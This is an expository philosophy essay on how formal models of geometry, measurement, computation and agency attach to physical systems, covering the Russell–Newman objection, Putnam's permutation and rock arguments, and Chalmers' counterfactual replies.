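# How abstract models of computation, belief and agency attach to physical systems

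## What connects a formal system to the world

A formal system is a set of symbols with rules or axioms. It refers to nothing by itself, but people use formal systems to describe physical things. Engineers model a lift controller as a machine that passes through numbered states, economists model a shopper as someone who maximises a quantity called utility, and computer scientists model a program as an agent with beliefs and a goal. Each model needs a mapping, which assigns physical states, objects or events to the elements of the formal system. Without a mapping, the model is neither true nor false of the lift, the shopper or the program.

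With enough freedom in choosing how to map a formal system onto a physical one, a philosopher can interpret a rock as running any program, or a boulder on a slope as having the goal of reaching the bottom. If such mappings count, we learn nothing about a system from being told that it computes or wants something. So the mappings have to be restricted, and the restrictions might come from the physical system or from the person who describes it. Where they come from determines whether agents, goals and decisions are part of nature or a way of describing it. Mathematicians and physicists faced a simpler version of this problem in geometry around 1900.

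### Geometry

David Hilbert's *Foundations of Geometry* (1899) treated "point", "line" and "lies on" as placeholders, whereas an older tradition took the axioms of geometry as truths about points and lines that everyone supposedly knew already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* gives a small example with two axioms: there are at least two points, and every point lies on at least two lines. Suppose the points are Anna and Ben, the lines are a choir and a chess club, and "lies on" means "belongs to". The axioms are then true if both people belong to both clubs. Hilbert wrote to the logician Gottlob Frege in December 1899 that his points could be the system "love, law, chimney-sweep". If the axioms held for those things, Pythagoras' theorem would too.

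Hilbert used this freedom to show that geometry is consistent if the theory of real numbers is. He read "point" as a pair of real numbers, which turned the geometric axioms into theorems about numbers. Frege objected that an axiom expresses a thought about a fixed subject, so changing the subject produces a different thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates one reading of his complaint with the sentences "Jones had a nightmare" and "Jones didn't have a dream". They contradict each other in English, but their logical forms are compatible. Both are true if "Jones" refers to the number 7, "had a nightmare" means "is prime" and "had a dream" means "is greater than 12". Scholars still disagree about whether Frege misunderstood Hilbert's method or meant something else by consistency. On either reading, a theory's form does not determine what the theory is about.

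Einstein's *Geometry and Experience* (1921) argues that axiomatic geometry deals in "empty conceptual schemata" and implies nothing about how real objects behave. To make predictions with it, one has to add the claim that solid bodies can be arranged in the same ways as bodies in three-dimensional Euclidean geometry. This addition turns geometry into "practical geometry", a branch of physics that measurement can refute. Einstein said that he could not have formulated relativity without this view. In a rotating frame of reference, moving rods contract, so rods laid out there do not obey Euclid's rules, which matters for geometry only if geometry is taken to describe rods.

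The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called the added sentence a coordinating definition because it pairs a concept with a physical thing. It can pair "equal length" with a solid rod carried from place to place, or "straight line" with the path of a light ray. Reichenbach (1957), in *The Philosophy of Space & Time*, used a thought experiment to show why measurement cannot replace the pairing. In it, a huge sheet of glass, flat except for a hemispherical hump, lies above an opaque plane, and people live on both surfaces. Light from above shines through the glass, and every measuring rod there casts a shadow on the plane. A force on the plane stretches and shrinks everything there, including rods and bodies, to match the shadows. The people on the plane therefore get the same measurements as the people on the glass, and conclude that they too live on a surface with a hump.

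If heat were distorting the measurements, the people making them could detect it, because copper and wood expand by different amounts. They could not detect a force this way if it affected all materials equally and no wall could block it. So no one can tell from the measurements which surface has the hump until someone defines what counts as equal length.

Henri Poincaré thought that experiments can test geometry and physical law only together, so one can always keep Euclidean geometry and adjust the physics. Einstein granted that Poincaré was right in the long run, since rods are made of atoms and a finished physics would derive their behaviour, but held that the physics of 1921 still had to take rods and clocks as given. Reichenbach, in *The Philosophical Significance of the Theory of Relativity*, answered that the choice of geometry is free only until equal length is defined. Whether Chicago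 lies to the left of New York depends on where one stands, but it is a fact that it does so as seen from Washington. Similarly, experiment can test the claim that space is Euclidean only when the claim includes a definition of equal length, as in "space is Euclidean if solid rods define equal length".

One could also decide that a rod counts as twice as long once it has moved. This would yield another geometry for the same physical facts, much as "21 feet" and "7 yards" are different numbers for the same room. Reichenbach called such pairs equivalent descriptions. But he noticed that if space is closed like a sphere, a Euclidean description makes some light signals travel to infinity and return from the other side in a finite time. Requiring effects to spread continuously from their causes rules out that description. This requirement comes from outside geometry, and it excludes mappings that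 measurement alone allows. Many of the proposals about computation and agency are attempts to find a principle that does the same.

### Length

The measurement of length is a mapping that works, and it is simple enough to take apart. Start with a set of straight, rigid rods and two things that one can do with them. Lay two rods side by side, flush at one end, and the one that sticks out at the other end is longer. Lay them end to end, and they make a combined rod. Write *a* ≻ *b* for "*a* is longer than *b*", and *a* ∘ *b* for the two rods end to end. To measure length is to give each rod *a* a number φ(*a*) such that

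- *a* ≻ *b* exactly when φ(*a*) > φ(*b*), and
- φ(*a* ∘ *b*) = φ(*a*) + φ(*b*).

Such a mapping preserves structure, meaning that each relation among the rods corresponds to a relation among the numbers. We build it by laying identical copies of a short rod end to end beside the rod we want to measure and counting how many it takes to match its length. If the rod is longer than 480 one-millimetre copies but shorter than 481, its length is between 480 and 481 millimetres. Using shorter copies narrows this range.

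The two conditions fix everything about the numbers except the unit. If *n* copies of the short rod match *b* and *m* copies match *c*, then by the second condition φ(*b*) is *n* times the short rod's number and φ(*c*) is *m* times it. The ratio of the two lengths is therefore *n*/*m*, whatever the short rod's number is. Numbers assigned under both conditions can differ only by a constant positive factor, as metres differ from inches. Results of this kind are called representation theorems. They establish that anything meeting certain axioms can be described by numbers of a certain sort, and how far those numbers are fixed. Much less is fixed without the second condition, since three rods in ascending order could then get 1, 2 and 3, or just as well 1, 50 and 51.

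The scheme has content because it can fail. It requires that if *a* is longer than *b*, then *a* with *c* added is longer than *b* with *c* added, and that enough copies of the shortest rod are together longer than the longest rod. Under a crude comparison, *b* may look equal to *c*, and *c* to *d*, while *b* looks longer than *d*, in which case no assignment of numbers fits.

The claim that only the unit is free presupposes two earlier choices. The first is how to assign numbers to lengths. A surveyor who recorded the square of every length could not add the results, but could combine *x* and *y* correctly by the rule *x* + 2√(*xy*) + *y*. The second is how to combine the rods. *Alternative Scales for Extensive Measurement* considers joining them at right angles instead of end to end. If the combined rod runs between the two free ends, rods of 3 and 4 make a rod of 5, and the squares of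 the lengths add up, since 9 + 16 = 25. The paper argues that this is too poor an alternative to count as one. But the right-angled operation also meets the conditions for a numerical scale, so the reason for rejecting it must be something other than a failure to meet them, and convenience is an obvious candidate.

### Machines, policies and goals

A model of a program or an agent has more structure than a list of numbers. A finite automaton, for example, is an abstract machine with finitely many states and a rule giving the next state, and it may also have inputs and outputs. In a turnstile, a coin changes the state from "locked" to "unlocked", and a push changes it back. Implementation is the relation that holds when a physical system really carries out a given abstract computation, and most of the difficulty is in saying what counts as really carrying it out. A log of one afternoon at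 the turnstile contains only the transitions that happened. But someone who says that the turnstile implements the automaton usually means to include counterfactuals too, which are statements about what would have happened if a state or input had been different, such as that the gate would have stayed shut if nobody had paid.

A policy is a rule that gives a system's action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. A thermostat's policy is to heat below 20°C and otherwise stay off. A reward function assigns numbers to situations and actions to represent what the system is trying to obtain. For the thermostat, it might assign 1 to each minute that the room is at 20°C and 0 to any other minute. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred options have a higher expected value, which is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. Someone whose utilities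 are 10 for tea, 6 for coffee and 0 for no drink will choose a guaranteed coffee over a coin toss between tea and nothing, because the coffee has an expected value of 6 and the coin toss has 5. Another representation theorem addresses whether an observer can recover such numbers from a person's choices.

Description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program, in a chosen language, that produces an object. *Real Patterns*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991), uses the example of a picture made of 900 black or white dots, which takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If the picture consists of ten rows of ninety dots, each with ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, a short instruction is enough to reproduce it. Any stray dots must be listed as exceptions, and with enough exceptions the instruction saves no bits. Naming the picture "F" doesn't help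 either, because a scheme with a name for every possible 900-dot picture needs names about 900 bits long.

### Triviality and underdetermination

Mappings can fail in two ways that are easy to confuse, and the first is by being trivial. A triviality result is a proof that, under a given definition, every system or nearly every one satisfies the model. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) cites a short one from work on inferring goals from behaviour. If a reward function assigns zero to everything, every action is optimal because no action gets more reward than any other. The function therefore fits a working thermostat, a broken thermostat and even a rock, if its rolling counts as a decision. We therefore learn nothing about a system from the fact that it optimises some reward function.

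Underdetermination occurs when all the facts considered fit several incompatible interpretations. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask what a mouse wants when it runs through a maze to a piece of cheese. It might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and each step it takes fits all three goals.

Fixing one problem may leave the other unsolved. Suppose we require a goal to predict behaviour better than random choice would. This rules out the zero reward, and it rules out wanting cheese as a goal for a rock that cannot move. The mouse still has all three of its goals, because they predict the same steps. Suppose instead that we break ties by always picking the goal with the shortest description. The mouse then has exactly one goal, but so does the rock, presumably the zero reward, since few functions have a shorter description.

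Having several descriptions of the same thing is not always a problem. An architect can measure a room in feet or yards, because a conversion rule links the two and the choice doesn't change any fact about the room. The mouse's possible goals, however, predict different behaviour once someone swaps the cheese for bread, so more experiments can reduce this kind of underdetermination. Philosophers disagree about whether any would remain once all the behaviour was known, and about what it would mean if some did.

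### Three views of agents and goals

One view holds that agents and goals are objective features of some systems. In the version that Dennett attributes to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, beliefs are structures in the brain, written as formulae in an inner language of thought, and everyday talk about beliefs works because it detects those structures despite the noise. List (2019), in *The naturalistic case for free will part 2*, reaches a similar view by a different argument. He argues that people are agents and that rocks, tomatoes, armchairs and stoves are not. His example in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* is a pair of taxi drivers who each take him where he asks to go. It would be far too complicated to describe what the two journeys have in common in terms of neurons and engines, but it is easy once we say that both drivers understood the request and meant to carry it out. Physicists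 believe in particles and fields for the same reason, that their explanations need them. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Why Free Will Is Real* reports the argument, no future biology or physics will explain the behaviour better.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) argues that a model's explanatory success is not enough to establish agency. It holds that an agent determines its own goals, and that models describing agents from outside are suspect because their results may depend on the observer's assumptions.

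Dennett holds that beliefs and goals are real patterns visible only from a certain point of view, which he calls the intentional stance. Someone taking this stance predicts a system's behavior by treating it as rational and ascribing beliefs and desires to it. For Dennett, a pattern exists if some description of the data is shorter than a dot-by-dot listing, whether or not anyone has found it. A picture of black bars printed as a string of hexadecimal digits would look random to us, but the pattern would still be there for a creature with other senses or interests. *Math for AI safety* (2026) adopts the intentional stance for AI agents as a stopgap because precise mathematical definitions of goal and belief are still missing.

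Dennett openly accepts a difficult consequence of this view, that there may be no deeper fact about which of two rival interpretations is right. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a third, Ella. Both predict her behavior well, but they fail on different occasions, and each dismisses his own failures as noise. Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. On Dennett's account, even her suicide need not show that Brown was right about her real beliefs. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius. Dennett thinks this comparison understates how much interpretations can differ, and he seems correct, because the two temperature scales never lead to different predictions. It is harder to say whether two interpreters could keep predicting equally well indefinitely, since his case is invented.

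Abel and colleagues reach a related position from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by reward. They argue that calling something an agent requires first choosing a frame, which consists of a boundary, a set of causal variables, and standards for what counts as a goal and as adaptation. For example, a policy that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in its rule does. This resembles Reichenbach's view of geometry, in which the answer is definite once the definition is in place. But Reichenbach could point to the transformation that converts one description into another, whereas Abel and colleagues leave even the mathematical definition of a frame to later work. Rajcic and Søgaard draw the more deflationary conclusion that a score for goal-directedness indicates only how well a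 formal model fits a system.

According to the third view, goals and beliefs are useful fictions. The Earth and the Moon are not points, but treating them as points is accurate enough for many calculations of their gravitational attraction. A fictionalist interprets "the thermostat wants 20°C" in the same way, and perhaps "she believes it is raining" too, and so does not have to explain how a piece of brain comes to be about rain. Critics answer that treating something as a fiction seems to require the same kind of attitudes that the theory calls fictional. This objection applies only to fictionalism about human minds, because someone who is a fictionalist only about thermostats can accept that the person using the fiction has a real mind.

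People who hold these views may agree on every prediction, but they disagree about cases where two interpretations of a system would always predict its behavior equally well. A realist like Fodor thinks that at most one is true, even if nobody can discover which. Dennett thinks that both may describe real patterns. A fictionalist thinks that neither is true and picks the more convenient one.

Four questions help to locate any particular case in this dispute:

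1. What does the mapping assign to what?
2. What restricts it?
3. How many mappings survive the restriction?
4. What changes with the choice among the survivors?

In the rod example, the mapping assigns numbers to lengths. The two conditions leave one possible mapping for each choice of unit, and these mappings differ only in their numerals. In Ella's case, the mapping assigns beliefs and desires to a person's behaviour. Predictive success leaves at least two possible mappings, and they imply different answers about whether she will live.

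## Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the physical world

Hilbert's axioms leave open which objects they are about. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that physics as a whole is similarly limited, because it describes how the causes of our perceptions are related to one another, but not what they are like in themselves.

Russell starts from percepts, such as the patches of colour and the noises we notice, because all the evidence for physics consists of them. He assumed that different percepts have different causes, so someone who hears two notes at once is receiving two physically different stimuli. We can arrange notes from low to high, so the stimuli must also form a series, ordered by some feature that corresponds to pitch, but we can't tell what that feature is by listening. We can also infer from the difference between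 blue and red that the stimuli differ, but not that anything outside us has the blueness we see. Russell thought that if one person saw red wherever another saw green, and vice versa, nobody could find out and it would do no harm.

Russell defined two relations as having the same structure if we can pair the things they relate one to one, so that whenever two things stand in the first relation, their partners stand in the second, and vice versa. A map has the same structure as the region it depicts, and a gramophone record has the same structure as its music. If we draw a dot for each person in a group and join the dots of people who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although being joined by a line is nothing like knowing someone.

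### Newman's objection

The Cambridge mathematician Max Newman replied to Russell in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). He argued that if we know only that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we know little more than how many things there are. For example, if the structure is a chain of three members and the world consists of a cup, the moon and a king, then listing the three in any order gives a relation with that structure.

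1. Describe the chain using the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Its relation holds from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, and between no other pairs.
2. Pair 1 with the cup, 2 with the moon and 3 with the king.
3. Define a relation *S* that holds from one object to another exactly when the chain's relation holds between their numbers. So *S* holds from the cup to the moon and from the moon to the king, and between no other pairs.
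4. Compare *S* with the chain. They match pair for pair, because we defined *S* so that they would. The cup, the moon and the king therefore stand in a relation with the structure of a three-member chain.

The same construction works for any structure and any collection with at least as many members. We can pair each member *x* of the structure with a different member *f*(*x*) of the collection, and let *S* hold from *f*(*x*) to *f*(*y*) exactly when the original relation holds from *x* to *y*. Any members left over can stay outside the relation. The claim that such a relation exists is therefore false only when there are too few things. Our three objects have six relations of this kind, one for each order in which we can number them.

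Once someone names the relation, however, a claim about the order can be false. "Heavier than" puts the three objects in the order moon, king, cup, so it does not put the king first. Newman concluded that a statement about structure is important only when it concerns a definite relation. The measurement of length succeeds for the same reason, since it starts from a definite relation, one rod sticking out beyond another.

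Newman thought "matter consists of atoms" was a good example of a structural claim with real content. In his sense, the stations of the London Underground are also atoms, because we can draw the layout of each station separately and then a map on which each station is a dot. Physicists needed evidence to show that matter has this structure. But if the claim were only that some relation organises the world this way, it would be true of any world with enough parts.

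Newman showed that it doesn't help to exclude relations that are mere lists of pairs, as *S* arguably is. He called such relations fictitious. Suppose there are four events, which we name *a*, α, β and γ, and we want a relation that links *a* to each of the others and links nothing else. "Has a name from a different alphabet" does this, and it is more than a list. To exclude this trivial relation too, Russell would have to say that the world's structure comes from an *important* relation. But on his theory, all we know about any of these relations is which things it holds between, and that is the same for every candidate. Importance would therefore have to be a basic, unanalysable quality of the world, which Newman thought absurd.

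The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced the same problem in 1928 and more or less accepted the kind of answer Newman had rejected. According to William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman's *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, Carnap distinguished "founded" relations, which are natural and which we can experience, from arbitrary lists of pairs, and suggested treating "founded" as an undefined concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman side with Newman, and it is hard to see how we could use logic to identify which relations we can experience.

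Russell wrote to Newman on 24 April 1928 that his claim that we know only structure was "either false or trivial", and that he was "somewhat ashamed" not to have noticed. He explained that he had not really meant it, and had always assumed that percepts and unperceived events can overlap in space and time and that we can perceive this kind of overlap. That assumption supplies the definite relation Newman had asked for. But Newman had already objected that if we can know one relation directly, there seems to be no reason why we can't know other things that aren't structural. Demopoulos and Friedman add that Russell never explained how we come to know the overlap relation.

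Gregory Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, thinks that Russell conceded less than this. Russell remarks in the letter that a claim about the number of things is not quite trivial if the number is finite, and Landini argues that he meant "not finite". Three things in a row have the same structure whichever comes first, but infinitely many things can form rows with different structures. For example, the row 1, 2, 3, … has no last member, but it gets one if we move 1 to the end. Since an infinite number of things does not settle their structure, Landini infers that Russell's theory had already escaped the problem as Russell understood it. Newman's own problem remains, because an infinite collection has relations of both kinds, so it is still trivial to say that a relation of either kind exists. Landini is more persuasive when he argues that we can know that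 percepts are correlated with their causes without knowing what the causes are like.

### Ramsey sentences

Later philosophers gave Russell's idea a more precise form, named after the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. Divide a theory's vocabulary into observational terms *O*₁, …, *O*ₙ, such as "iron filing", and theoretical terms *T*₁, …, *T*ₘ, such as "magnetic field", and write the theory as Θ(*O*₁, …, *O*ₙ; *T*₁, …, *T*ₘ). To get its Ramsey sentence, replace each theoretical term with a variable and assert that something fits:

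∃*t*₁ … ∃*t*ₘ Θ(*O*₁, …, *O*ₙ; *t*₁, …, *t*ₘ)

A toy theory might consist of two claims: every place next to a magnet is magnetised, and iron filings in a magnetised place line up. Its Ramsey sentence is "There is a property such that every place next to a magnet has it, and iron filings in any place that has it line up." The theory predicts that iron filings next to a magnet line up. If they do, the Ramsey sentence is true, because being next to a magnet is such a property. Someone who didn't believe in magnetic fields could accept the Ramsey sentence.

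Demopoulos and Friedman argued in 1985 that this happens in general. If a theory is consistent and all its observational consequences are true, then set theory guarantees that its Ramsey sentence is also true, as long as the world contains the right number of things. Jeffrey Ketland stated the condition more exactly in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification* (2004). The Ramsey sentence is true just when the theory has a model of suitable size that agrees with everything observable. A model here is an assignment of objects and relations to the theory's terms that makes the theory true. This result is less drastic than Newman's, and *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) warns against confusing the two. A failed prediction would refute a Ramsey sentence, so the sentence does more than state how many things there are, but it adds very little to the predictions.

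This matters to structural realists, such as the philosopher John Worrall, who think that science gets the structure of the unobservable world right. In *Ramsey Sentence Realism as an Answer to the Pessimistic Meta-Induction*, Mark Newman (2005) describes Worrall as holding that successful theories have the right mathematical structure and that their failures come from claiming too much about what their terms stand for. If a Ramsey sentence expresses all that Worrall wants to keep, he is claiming little more than that the theories predict well, which opponents of realism already accept.

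Structural realists have replied that a trivial claim can still be informative. Ioannis Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, argues that Newman never showed that claims about structure are uninformative, and that such claims may be the most we can hope for. He is right that a Ramsey sentence can be informative, but in the magnet example it gives information only about iron filings, not about fields. Friedman (2011) argues in *Carnap on theoretical terms* that Newman's objection is less of a problem for Carnap's later theory. Carnap split a theory into its Ramsey sentence and a second sentence, which states that if anything fits the theory's description, the things its terms refer to do. He wanted to stay neutral between realism and the view that theories are only tools for prediction, so he did not need the Ramsey sentence to give much information about unobservable things.

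### Putnam's permutation argument

In *Models and Reality* (1980), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam used results from mathematical logic to extend the problem from theoretical terms to words in general. He later gave a similar argument that a rock runs every program. His simplest argument about words requires only a permutation, a reshuffling of the objects in the world.

We can map the cup to the moon, the moon to the king, and the king to the cup, and then reinterpret the language to match. Each name now refers to the object its old referent is mapped to, and each predicate applies to the objects its old instances are mapped to. "The king" now refers to the cup, and "wears a crown", which used to apply only to the king, now applies only to the cup. So "The king wears a crown" is still true. "The moon wears a crown" is still false, because "the moon" now refers to the king and the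 predicate no longer applies to him.

In general, if π is the permutation, an object *a* belongs to a set *P* exactly when π(*a*) belongs to the reshuffled set π(*P*). The same holds for pairs of objects, and so for relations. Sentences built with "and", "not" and "every" also keep their truth values, because their parts do and the reshuffled world contains the same objects. So a complete list of true sentences would not determine what even one name refers to.

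PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument* gives an example in which "cat" applies to cherries. Putnam didn't believe that our words refer in this way, and he took the absurd result to count against metaphysical realism, the view that even an ideal theory might be false. On David Lewis's reconstruction in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), Putnam reasons that our words refer to whatever makes our theory true. Newman's construction guarantees that almost any world contains things that make it true, so an ideal theory could hardly be false.

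Putnam argued that we can't rule out this reinterpretation by saying that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause us to use the word. He considered that explanation just more theory. We can add the sentence "Cats cause people to say 'cat'" to everything else we believe, and then reassign what "cause" refers to, along with the other words, so that the sentence stays true while "cat" still refers to cherries.

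Lewis thought that this answer missed the point, as the philosopher Michael Devitt had also argued. Someone who says that causation fixes reference means that words must be causally connected to the things they refer to, not that a sentence about causation must come out true. No reinterpretation of the word "cause" connects cherries to our use of "cat". Putnam can always ask what "causation" refers to in this reply, and in every reply after it, so his opponent will never win the debate, but Lewis noted that the opponent may still be right.

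Lewis also explained why Putnam's answer is tempting. We often give a word its reference by describing what it stands for. A detective can introduce "Jack the Ripper" as a name for whoever committed certain murders, because "murder" already refers to something. The method fails if we try to introduce every word at once, as standing for whatever makes our whole theory true. Something besides our descriptions must therefore restrict what words refer to.

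### Natural properties

Following a suggestion by the philosopher G. H. Merrill, Lewis put the restriction on the things referred to, because he didn't want to leave this job to causation. Most classes of things are arbitrary, but a few reflect real similarities in nature, and these are better candidates for reference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* quotes his complaint about treating all classes alike: "too much structure is no better than none."

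Naturalness comes in degrees. Lewis ranked the class of silver things above the class of metal things, and both above the class of green things. The "grue" things, which are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise, rank lower still. The fundamental properties of physics, such as mass and charge, rank highest and are perfectly natural. According to *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, any other property is less natural the longer its shortest definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones. This measure resembles description length, except that nature determines the language. An interpretation then has to balance the naturalness of what the words refer to against how much of what people say comes out true.

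Appealing to naturalness rules out the cherries, even though cherries seem about as natural a class as cats, because a permutation that swaps each cat with a cherry also changes what other words apply to. "Animal" would have to apply to every animal except cats, plus some cherries. The scrambled interpretation therefore makes the same sentences true, but the classes it assigns to words are much less natural overall. Lewis accepted that some ambiguity would remain. The philosopher W. V. Quine had asked whether a foreign word refers to rabbits or to attached parts of rabbits, and Lewis thought that rabbits were only slightly more natural, if at all.

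Lewis thought it would be better to start from beliefs and desires than from words, but that the same problem would arise there, and he proposed the same solution. Naturalness could therefore restrict the mappings that turn physical systems into agents, but the restriction is likely to be weak. Beliefs and goals are much less natural than mass and charge, and rival goals for the same animal may be about equally natural.

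Lewis allowed two accounts of what makes a property natural. There might be universals, which are single properties that many things literally share, or objective resemblance might be a basic fact that we can't explain further. On the second account, he accepts something very like the unanalysable importance that Newman called absurd. But Lewis is in a better position than Russell, because he never claimed that structure is all we know. He also has to meet another of Newman's demands, to show that some structures do not come from any natural relation. If every list of pairs had a natural relation behind it, it would again be trivial to say that one exists.

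Explaining how we could know which properties are natural is harder. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis answers that physicists discover them together with the laws of nature. He took the laws to be the regularities in whichever true system best combines simplicity with information. Physicists had good reason to believe in quark colours, for example, because they could find no satisfactory system of laws without them.

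How simple a theory is depends on the vocabulary used to state it. For any theory, we can invent a predicate *F* that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory is true, and then state the whole theory as "Everything is *F*". Lewis ruled this out by requiring the basic laws to mention only perfectly natural properties. We therefore need to know which properties are natural to judge which system is simplest, even though we find out which are natural by looking for the simplest system.

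Lewis called this a package deal, and it works well enough if one package is clearly better than the rest. But suppose two theories make the same predictions using different basic properties, and each is simple in its own vocabulary. Reichenbach would have called them equivalent descriptions. Lewis has to say that one may be closer to nature than the other, even if no experiment could tell us which. Bas van Fraassen (1997), in a paper also called *Putnam's Paradox*, calls Lewis's solution "anti-nominalism" because it requires a real division between natural and arbitrary classes. Eddon and Meacham try to do without this division in *No Work For a Theory of Universals* (2015), reworking several of Lewis's theories, including his theory of reference, so that they no longer need natural properties.

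## A rock that runs every program

Putnam's permutation argument assigns words to new objects without changing which sentences are true. In 1988 he used a similar freedom to assign the states of a program to the states of a rock. He was arguing against functionalism, which he had helped to found in the 1960s. Functionalists hold that something has a mind because of how its states lead to one another and to behaviour, whatever it is made of. On the computational version of this theory, anything that runs the right program has a mind. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality*, Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open system, meaning one that its surroundings can affect, implements every finite automaton without inputs or outputs. A rock is an open system, so if running some automaton of this kind were enough for a mind, rocks would have minds.

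The philosopher David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the construction before criticising it. Putnam's example is an automaton with two states, A and B, which always goes from A to B and from B to A. To show that a rock implements it between 12:00 and 12:07, he proceeds in four steps:

1. Divide the seven minutes into one-minute intervals.
2. Group together all the total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, and call the group *s*₁. A total state describes the rock at one instant in every physical detail. Do the same for the other minutes to get *s*₂ to *s*₇.
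3. Say that the rock is in state *a* whenever it is in *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇, and in state *b* whenever it is in *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆.
4. Map *a* to A and *b* to B. The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the automaton does.

Other automata need only a different grouping. For an automaton that goes through the states ABCABCA, we group minutes 1, 4 and 7 as A, minutes 2 and 5 as B, and minutes 3 and 6 as C. A longer run needs more intervals.

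The construction assumes that the rock's total state never repeats. If the rock had the same total state at 12:01 as at 12:00, that state would have to count as both *a* and *b*. Putnam argued that this can't happen because electromagnetic and gravitational signals from natural clocks reach every ordinary object and keep changing it. Chalmers notes that signals from several sources might sometimes cancel out, but he grants the assumption, since a proof limited to systems that never repeat would still be a strong result.

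Chalmers sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could rule out *a*, so he doesn't reject it as a real state of the rock for lumping together four unrelated minutes. Lewis's ranking of properties by naturalness would put *a* very low, but the ranking doesn't fix where to draw the line. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, adds that legitimate physical states are often groupings too. A single state of a desktop computer can cover electrical signals in different components in different places.

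### What the rock would have done

Chalmers argues instead that the rock doesn't satisfy the right counterfactuals. When we say a system implements an automaton that goes from state A to state B, we mean that the system would go from the corresponding physical state *a* to *b* however it had got into *a*. Putnam showed only that the rock went from *a* to *b* on one occasion.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we label T and T+2 as "0" and the other two temperatures as "1", the rock goes through the sequence 0101, like an automaton that keeps switching between two states. But in the evening, a rock at T would cool down. The sun produced the sequence, and being at T does not make a rock go to T+1. Putnam's rock depends just as much on its surroundings.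 Sprevak points out that the construction does not specify what the rock would have done if one more photon had hit it at the start.

Putnam tried to show that *a* causes *b* by arguing that someone with unlimited mathematical ability could work out the rock's later states from its present state, the laws of nature and the influences reaching it from outside. Chalmers objects that this prediction relies on information about influences that will reach the rock during the next minute. It is unsurprising that we can predict the next state with that information, and our doing so doesn't show that the present state produces it.

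Putnam's method also matches no part of the rock's history to states that the automaton never visits. Suppose the automaton has three more states, C, D and E, with rules that take C to D and D to E. A run that starts in A never reaches them, so nothing in the rock's history corresponds to C. But a machine that really implemented the automaton would go into D if someone put it into C. Chalmers says that Putnam has matched the rock to a trace, the list of states that an automaton goes through on one run. Many automata share the trace ABABABA but differ in what they would do from C. Likewise, the turnstile's log for one afternoon fits many automata that would behave differently on other runs.

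Lewis judges what would have happened by considering the possible worlds most similar to ours. Putnam's general complaint about counterfactuals was that "similar" is vaguer than the notion he was trying to explain. Chalmers replies that his requirement doesn't involve similarity, because the transition has to happen in all situations, or perhaps most, in which the system is in *a*. Gravity likewise acts between any two masses, not only between 12:00 and 12:07 today. This requirement is clearer than Lewis's notion, but "perhaps most" leaves open which situations count. Every real computer fails if it gets hot enough, so some situations have to be excluded, and Sprevak expects the choice to vary with context.

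### A clock and a dial

In the 1990s many philosophers thought they could refute the claim that a rock runs every program by requiring a system to satisfy the program's counterfactuals. According to Sprevak, Chalmers at first also presented this requirement as sufficient. But in his 1996 paper, Chalmers shows that a slightly better-equipped rock satisfies every counterfactual he had asked for.

The rock needs a clock, which is any part that runs reliably through a series of states whatever happens around it. It also needs a dial, a part with many settings that stays at whichever setting someone gives it. Chalmers thinks that most objects already contain both, with marks on the surface as a possible dial, and Sprevak observes that one could always put a wristwatch inside. Take an automaton that goes from A to B and back, and from C to D and back. We can label the combinations of clock and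 dial like this:

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

With the dial at 1, the rock goes through ABAB. It never visits C on this run, but C now corresponds to the dial being at 2 while the clock is at 1 or 3. If the rock were in either of those states, the clock would take it to a state labelled D. The transitions are reliable because the clock is reliable. The same method works for any automaton without inputs, since we can add a row for each state that hasn't come up yet. The last column has no successor, a small problem that Chalmers solves by supposing that the clock never runs out of states.

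So every system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) still lists this problem among the objections to the idea that computation could make a machine conscious. The objection is that we can match even a full set of counterfactuals if we may group physical states as we like.

Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are the wrong tool for describing minds. They can only follow a fixed sequence of states, which may end in a loop, and a clock can do that too. A wind-up toy or a videotape of someone's life could go through the same sequence of states as a person, but the person would have acted differently if the world had been different. Chalmers argues that even for someone who is blind, deaf and paralysed, we can count stimulation of the optic nerve or the visual cortex as input. The person's state would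 change if something stimulated the visual cortex, and this is true even while nothing is stimulating it.

### Remembering every input

Putnam accepted that a rock cannot implement every automaton with inputs and outputs, because we are less free to decide what counts as an input or an output. Sprevak shows that if any physical event could stand for any input, we could treat a thin layer at the rock's surface as a second rock and find the inputs and outputs there by the original method. But if a word processor has to take keystrokes and produce written text, a brick wall isn't one, whatever its atoms are doing. The philosopher John Searle had suggested that a wall might be.

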